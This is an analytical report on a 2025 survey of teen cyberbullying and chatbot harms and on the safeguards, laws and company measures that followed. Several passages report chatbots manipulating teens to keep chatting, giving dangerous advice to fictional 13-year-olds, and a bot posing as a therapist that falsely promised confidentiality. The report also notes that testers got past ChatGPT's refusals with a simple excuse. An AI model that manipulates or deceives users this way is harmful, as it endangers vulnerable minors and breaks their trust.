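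The overall rates were the highest the center has recorded. In 2025, 33% of teens had been cyberbullied in the previous 30 days and 58% at some time in their lives, up from 17.4% and 36.5% in 2019 (Patchin and Hinduja, 2019). Most of the lifetime increase had happened by 2023, when the figure was 53.9%. Bullying may really have spread that fast, but a change in who answers online surveys could have contributed.

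Surveys by other organizations show lower rates, and more cyberbullying of girls.

| Survey | Period | Targets of online bullying | Boys and girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying Research Center, 2025 | Past 30 days | 33% | More boys |
| CDC, 2023 | Past year | 16% | More girls |
| National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), 2016–17 | School year | About 3% | About three times as many girls |
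| NCES, 2021–22 | School year | About 4% | Not compared here |
| Pew | Ever | Nearly half | Older girls stand out |

NCES, a federal agency, reports online bullying as a share of bullied students, so its figures need converting to shares of all students. In 2016–17, 20% of students reported being bullied, and 15% of those said it happened online or by text, according to NCES's *New Data Show Growth in Online Bullying* (2019). That makes 3% of all students. For 2021–22, NCES put the share of students who were bullied at 19.2%, and swif.ai puts the online share of those at 22%. The comparison of boys and girls comes from CBS News' *As U.S. Cyberbullying Cases Continue To Rise Girls Report More Harassment*.

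A swif.ai blog post attributes the gap between the center's results and the CDC's mainly to the period covered, which is a lifetime for the center and 12 months for the CDC. But the center also found twice as many targets in a month as the CDC found in a year, which the period covered can't explain. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. The center asks about many specific acts, including being left out of a group chat, which was the most common form in 2025. A student might remember that but answer no when asked about being "electronically bullied". The figure in Pew Research Center's *9 facts about bullying in the U.S.*, which also covers specific acts such as name-calling, is much closer to the center's lifetime figure of 58%.

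The wording of the questions could also explain part of the difference between boys and girls. A boy whose teammates insult him in an online game may report the insults without calling them bullying. But Pew also asked about specific acts, and older girls were especially likely to report them.

Could false answers have produced the center's result? If boys were really targets no more often than girls, at 28.6%, the share of boys who would have had to say yes falsely is

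(0.366 − 0.286) / (1 − 0.286) ≈ 0.11

or 11%, even if every girl was honest. That is about seven times the share of younger boys whom the Finnish researchers excluded. It is close, however, to the 12% of young adults on the opt-in panel who claimed to be licensed to operate a submarine. Eleven percent of boys is between 5% and 6% of the whole sample, which is also below the 9% ceiling from the chatbot answers. False answers on that scale seem possible, but it is at least as likely that boys' experiences online have changed.

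The higher rates among 13-year-olds are easier to believe. In a World Health Organization study of more than 279,000 young people aged 11, 13 and 15, mostly in Europe, cyberbullying peaked at age 11 for boys and 13 for girls, swif.ai reports. Younger teens may well get into more trouble online than older ones, including with chatbots.

### Reasons to believe most of the answers

Differences in what the questions meant to teens are a much better explanation than false answers for the gap between Hinduja and Patchin's results and those of other surveys. False answers can't be the main reason, because too many teens would have had to give them. About 11% of chatbot users in two other surveys reported flirting or romance, compared with 34% in Hinduja and Patchin's. About a quarter of users would have had to claim romance falsely to produce that difference. Robb and Mann found that about one user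 in eight reported friendship, and more than half of users would have had to claim it falsely to reach Hinduja and Patchin's figure.

Teens who exaggerated harm should also have exaggerated how often they use chatbots, but only about 1 in 20 teens in this survey reported daily use, far below Pew's 28%. Users also distinguished between the harms. More than three times as many reported an uncomfortable request for personal information as reported bias, and more than half reported no harm.

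The reported harms are plausible. In tests from the same year, companion apps tried to keep users from leaving the chat, and ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to fictional 13-year-olds. These tests don't confirm the survey's percentages, but a teenager could easily have encountered a bad reply from a chatbot.

Teenagers can also answer surveys fairly reliably. In *Youth Risk Behavior Surveillance*, the CDC reports that students tend to give the same answers when asked again, though it can't determine how many over- or underreport. Random clicking would not produce such consistency, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

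Hinduja and Patchin's 2023 survey gives mixed evidence about the quality of their samples. Only about 8% of the people sampled both met the criteria and completed the questionnaire. Hispanic teens made up 9.6% of the cyberbullied respondents but roughly a quarter of American teenagers. Some of that gap may exist because the survey was only in English, which the researchers changed in 2025, or because Hispanic teens reported less cyberbullying.

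The 2023 answers were consistent with one another. Teens who reported more cyberbullying also reported more symptoms of trauma, and the two researchers' full model, which also included age, gender and race, accounted for 32% of the variation in those symptoms. The 18 cyberbullying questions had a reliability score of 0.914, where 1 would mean that answers to the different questions agreed perfectly. Honest teens with a range of experiences would produce results like these, but a group who jokingly chose the most extreme answer to every question would also produce them to some extent. The paper's description of its methods includes no trap questions or exclusion of implausible answers, which would have helped to tell the two groups apart.

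Hinduja and Patchin could use the chatbot data they already have to test whether joke answers raised the reported rates of harm. They could count the users who reported all 13 harms, check whether the same users also gave extreme answers about cyberbullying and sexting, and recalculate the rates without them. If the rate for self-harm stayed near 13%, users who ticked everything as a joke could not explain it. If it fell to 5%, the difference between boys and girls might shrink as well.

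## The safeguards the authors call for

Hinduja and Patchin recommend six safeguards, which Hinduja listed in Florida Atlantic University's release. He urged adults to talk with teenagers about chatbots openly and without judgment, and called for stronger AI literacy teaching in schools. He wanted chatbot companies to adopt content filters, protocols for users in distress, reliable age verification and regular independent audits. Hinduja cited no evidence in the release that any of the six works. By December 2026 California had passed laws requiring versions of all four company safeguards, but most of those requirements take effect in July 2027 or later.

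### Conversations and lessons

In an open conversation, a parent might ask a teenager what she uses a chatbot for, look at a favorite character with her, and hear her out before raising any worries. The aim is for her to tell the parent when a chatbot conversation goes wrong. This could help most with harms that teens keep to themselves, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. In RAND's survey, few of the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice when upset had told a trusted adult.

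Figueroa, who worked with colleagues at Hopelab and Stanford to interview 48 people aged 14 to 22, argues that safer AI is only part of the answer and that human support must become easier to get and less judgmental. One young woman thought she might speak up about her feelings more if she couldn't "hide behind a robot". Hinduja's call for "judgment-free" conversations makes sense because teenagers who lose their phones after confiding in a parent probably won't do so again. But even a very good conversation doesn't change what the chatbot writes.

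AI literacy means knowing how chatbots produce their replies, why the replies can be wrong or flattering, and what companies do with users' messages. In one lesson, students could describe the same quarrel to a chatbot from each side and see whether it agrees with both. Such teaching could reduce the harm from false information and make teens slower to share personal details. Thirteen-year-olds may benefit most, since they reported the most harm in Hinduja and Patchin's survey, and Common Sense Media found that younger teens trust AI companions significantly more than older teens do.

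Knowledge seems to protect less well against emotional tactics. Adults in the study by De Freitas and colleagues rated a goodbye that hinted at something more as more manipulative than a neutral one, but they were no more inclined to quit the app. Lessons are therefore more likely to help boys check facts than to help them log off.

### Filters and distress protocols

A content filter is software that checks a user's message, or the chatbot's draft reply, for categories such as self-harm or sexual content. If the text scores above a threshold, the system blocks the reply or replaces it with a safer one. Filters target inappropriate conversations and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. They can do little about the most common complaint in the survey, uncomfortable requests for personal information, because a question like "What school do you go to?" looks harmless on its own.

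Claude's refusals in the test about planned attacks show that companies can block a lot if they choose to. However, a simple excuse, such as needing the answer for a presentation, often got testers past ChatGPT's refusals. A stricter threshold would stop some of this, but it would also turn away more students who really do have a presentation. A filter that reads one message at a time will miss a plan that a teen reveals gradually over an hour.

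A distress protocol sets out what happens when the system detects signs that a user is in danger. The chatbot gives the number of a crisis line, and the company may also alert a parent or connect the user to a counselor. Of the safeguards, this one most directly addresses the encouragement of self-harm or suicidal thoughts that 13–15% of users reported.

Even chatbots with instructions for teen users often miss indirect signs of suicide risk. When they do catch the signs, giving a hotline number may not help, because people who get one often don't call. A button that connects the teen directly might work better than a number in a block of text, but that is a guess.

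Alerting a parent is more forceful and could save a teenager whose family has noticed nothing, but it could also endanger one whose distress comes from a violent father. Some teens who expect an alert will open an account their parents don't know about, so their parents won't be warned.

### Age checks by document and by estimate

A company that wants to treat minors differently has to know which users are minors, though age verification on its own doesn't make a chatbot safer. There are two main ways to check a user's age.

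To verify age by document, a user photographs an identity card and usually takes a selfie, and a vendor checks that the two match. This is accurate for adults who have the card. But many 13-year-olds have no photo ID, so the check separates adults with documents from everyone else. A teen may also borrow a parent's card. Adults lose privacy too, because they must link their legal identity to an account that may hold very intimate chats. In October 2025, the messaging service Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a vendor that handled appeals about age.

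Age estimation means guessing a user's age from their face or from behavior, such as the topics they raise. It requires no document, but mistakes are more common near the age limit. In tests published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2024, the best programs for estimating age from visa photos were off by about three years on average, enough to mistake a 16-year-old for a 19-year-old. Estimating age from behavior also requires the company to analyze every user's activity, including that of adults.

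Even a fairly good estimate misplaces many people on a large service. State attorneys general counted 21 million American accounts on Character.AI, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Suppose that a system recognized 90% of the minors and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults. It would then flag

0.90 × 2.1 million + 0.05 × 18.9 million ≈ 2.8 million

accounts, a third of which would belong to adults, and it would miss 210,000 minors. The two error rates are invented, but any company that estimates ages has to choose between more wrongly flagged adults and more missed minors. Companies can offer the flagged adults a document check, which brings back the privacy cost for that group.

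Many of these services already allow users as young as 13, so even a perfect age check would not help the 13-year-olds in the survey unless the version for minors were better.

### Independent audits

In an independent audit, a company lets outsiders examine its records, check whether its safety measures exist and work, and report what they find. An audit can reduce harm only indirectly, by revealing that a filter has stopped working, for example, or by giving the company a reason to check its safety measures beforehand.

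Outside researchers, who chose their own tests and published the results, have already found large differences between chatbots, including in how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. An auditor hired by a chatbot company may see internal documents that outsiders can't, but has less freedom to publish.

Audit results also go out of date quickly. Companies replace their models so often that an audit every two years could describe a product teens no longer use.

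### What state laws require

New York and California have both passed laws on companion chatbots. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) contains the text of New York's main duty, and Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* describes its enforcement. California passed SB 243 in 2025 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). In September 2026 it passed the much longer SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

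| | New York's companion law | California's SB 243 | California's SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Most duties July 1, 2027 |
| Users protected | All | All, with extra duties toward known minors | Under 18 |
| Main duties | Disclose that the companion is AI; detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | Disclose AI where users could be misled; keep a suicide protocol; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Assess risks; determine age; limit time; prevent simulated romance and other listed behavior; undergo audits |
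| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Prosecutors, up to $5,000 per child for negligence and $15,000 if intentional; harmed children can sue |

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots and most game characters and smart speakers. Because it is based on what a system can do, ChatGPT seems to fit, even though most people use it for other things.

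From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These reports would provide counts of actual referrals, which the survey can't. But they won't show how many teenagers were involved, because they exclude personal information and one user can trigger many referrals.

SB 1119 goes much further for minors, requiring reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, flattering the child excessively, discouraging breaks, or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. This list would cover several of the companion behaviors that researchers recorded in 2025. It is less clear whether a chatbot playing a vampire who courts the heroine of a teenager's story would be simulating romantic interest "in the child".

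The law also limits minors to one hour per session and two hours a day with any one company's chatbots, and requires push notifications to be off. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Few teens would notice the time limits, but the limits could matter a great deal to those who chat for hours, though these teens could switch to another company's app after two hours.

Another default turns off memory of earlier conversations, with looser rules from age 16. OpenAI argues that memory helps ChatGPT recognize worrying patterns, which is plausible because chatbots often miss risk that emerges gradually. The law partly allows for this by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory.

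Companies can rely mainly on an age bracket that a phone's operating system or app store sends to the app, or they can skip the age check and give every user most of the protections for children. The age bracket may be wrong if it comes from a birthday that somebody typed in while setting up the phone. Protecting every user this way avoids collecting documents, but adults may not accept it.

SB 1119 lets a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of notifying a parent. If the company does notify a parent, it must tell the child, and it needn't notify a parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. These rules are less strict than some coverage suggested. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote that companies must alert parents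 when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

The audit rules have large gaps. Companies must commission their first audit by January 2029 and another every two years, but those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That probably exempts many companion apps, which did worse than general-purpose chatbots in the tests by Liao and colleagues. Companies must commission an extra audit before a major update only if their own assessment shows a greater risk to children. The public gets a high-level summary, but the full report stays confidential even if the attorney general obtains it.

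SB 1119 may also create a gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, and the deletion has no delayed start date. Most California laws take effect on January 1 of the following year, so the three-hour reminders would end six months before the new protections begin.

### Federal action and other states

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to minors. Such orders collect information and don't require companies to change their products. Scrutiny from the commission and Congress influenced state chatbot proposals in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

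Congress has several competing proposals. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) described a rival Senate measure as an obstacle. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee later advanced four bills, some of them covering chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless".

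Senators from both parties have also sponsored bills specifically about chatbots. John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June, which would set a federal framework for safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported in July.

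State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026. In September, Pennsylvania's House passed one on AI companions, which a leading Republican criticized as invasive (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness*, 2026). McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies were pushing for legal definitions that would exempt some of their key products. Teens also have friendly and romantic chats with general-purpose chatbots, so such an exemption could leave out much of what the survey measured.

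### What the companies have done

OpenAI places users in ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. These users can't switch the protections off. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, also describes parental controls, alerts to parents in high-risk situations, and rules that bar the model from engaging in romance, encouraging emotional dependence or claiming to be human. O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, gives no error rate for the age estimates and no test of whether the model follows the rules in her article. An outside audit that Leong reported in 2026 rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk.

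Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Teens could still use Meta's general assistant.

Character.AI went furthest in restricting minors' use. In the fall of 2025 it limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, and in late November it barred them from open-ended chat. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

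Character.AI's bankruptcy raised a danger missing from Hinduja's list: a failed company may sell teenagers' chats. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million for the consumer app and user data one day after it was incorporated. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. Yet in one test, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist had promised that everything the user shared would stay between the two of them. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) called for the court to pause it until it was clear whether the company had ever had a right to the data.

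Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale still needs court approval. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service will continue, and it has said that minors' accounts and data will not go to the buyer.

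That exclusion depends on the company knowing which accounts belong to minors. If a 15-year-old signed up as a 20-year-old and the company never identified her as a minor, her chats would be transferred with the adults'. SB 1119 will prohibit companies from selling children's chatbot data, but only from July 2027.

### What a survey from 2025 can show about these measures

Hinduja said that the reported harm "signals that existing safeguards are falling short". If he and Patchin collected the answers in May 2025, he can only be describing the safeguards in place that spring. New York's law and SB 243 both came later, as did ChatGPT for Teens and Character.AI's restrictions. The survey is evidence that there was a problem and could serve as a baseline, but it can't show whether any of these measures has worked.

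Repeating the survey with the same questions would show whether reports of harm have fallen nationally. It would be much harder to credit a particular state's law. About 12% of Americans live in California, so a sample of 3,466 would include roughly 400 Californian teens and 240 users. With 23.1% reporting manipulation, the margin of error on the change between two such surveys would be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.231 × 0.769 / 240) ≈ 0.075

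or 7.5 percentage points. The law would have to remove about a third of the reports before the change stood out from chance. Companies may also change their products in every state at once, which would leave no comparison group.

### Barring minors or redesigning the product

Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions, and in 2025 it backed legislation to ban them for minors. One such bill, AB 1064, would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243. He objected that AB 1064 might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots (DLA Piper, 2025).

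His worry was reasonable. Every chatbot that Liao and colleagues tested produced some harmful behavior, including the one that did best on average, so a strict reading of "foreseeably capable" could have stopped teenagers from using Character.AI and also from using ChatGPT for homework. James Steyer of Common Sense Media called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger" (The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*).

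The best argument for a ban is that redesign relies on abilities chatbots don't yet have. They still miss indirect signs of suicide risk, and the warmth that makes a companion appealing also makes it hard to leave. A ban limited to companion apps wouldn't have to wait for better detection, and teenagers would lose little because they could still use general-purpose chatbots to study.

Opponents of a ban can reply that teens can use the same chatbot for companionship and for help with chemistry. A ban on companion apps would miss the many friendly chats that young people have with ChatGPT, while a ban on anything that can act as a companion would take away the chemistry help too. Some barred teens would sign up as adults and lose the protections of a teen account.

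Supporters of redesign also point to what teens would lose under a ban. A 16-year-old boy told Figueroa's team that a complete ban "just gets rid of all of the positives", and another teen asked for separate chatbots built for young people. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues for transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose, who works at a technology-policy think tank, rejects two of Hinduja's six proposals, age verification and content restrictions, as ineffective measures borrowed from social media rules. Parental controls also have critics. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, opposes a federal bill on the grounds given in the title.

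The strongest objection to redesign is that companies have a large say in what counts as safe. Gizmodo reported that lawmakers narrowed families' right to sue under SB 1119 a few days before it passed, after OpenAI's chief executive had contacted Newsom's side. It is unclear whether OpenAI had any part in the change. A company that earns more when users stay longer has a reason to do the minimum, and the first required audits are more than two years away.

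In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI merged their rival ballot proposals into one that would require age checks and prevent simulated romance with minors (Common Sense Media, 2026). SB 1119 takes much the same approach. The evidence supports this compromise better than a total ban or reliance on parental controls. Simulating romance and pleading with users to stay are specific behaviors that companies can train out of chatbots and outsiders can test for, and teenagers can get help with homework or a bad day without them.

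Whether teenagers barred from a chatbot stop using chatbots or switch to another one remains in dispute. Character.AI has removed open-ended chat for minors, and researchers could use device records to see whether its young users spent less time on chatbots afterward, moved to ChatGPT, or switched to companion apps with fewer safeguards.
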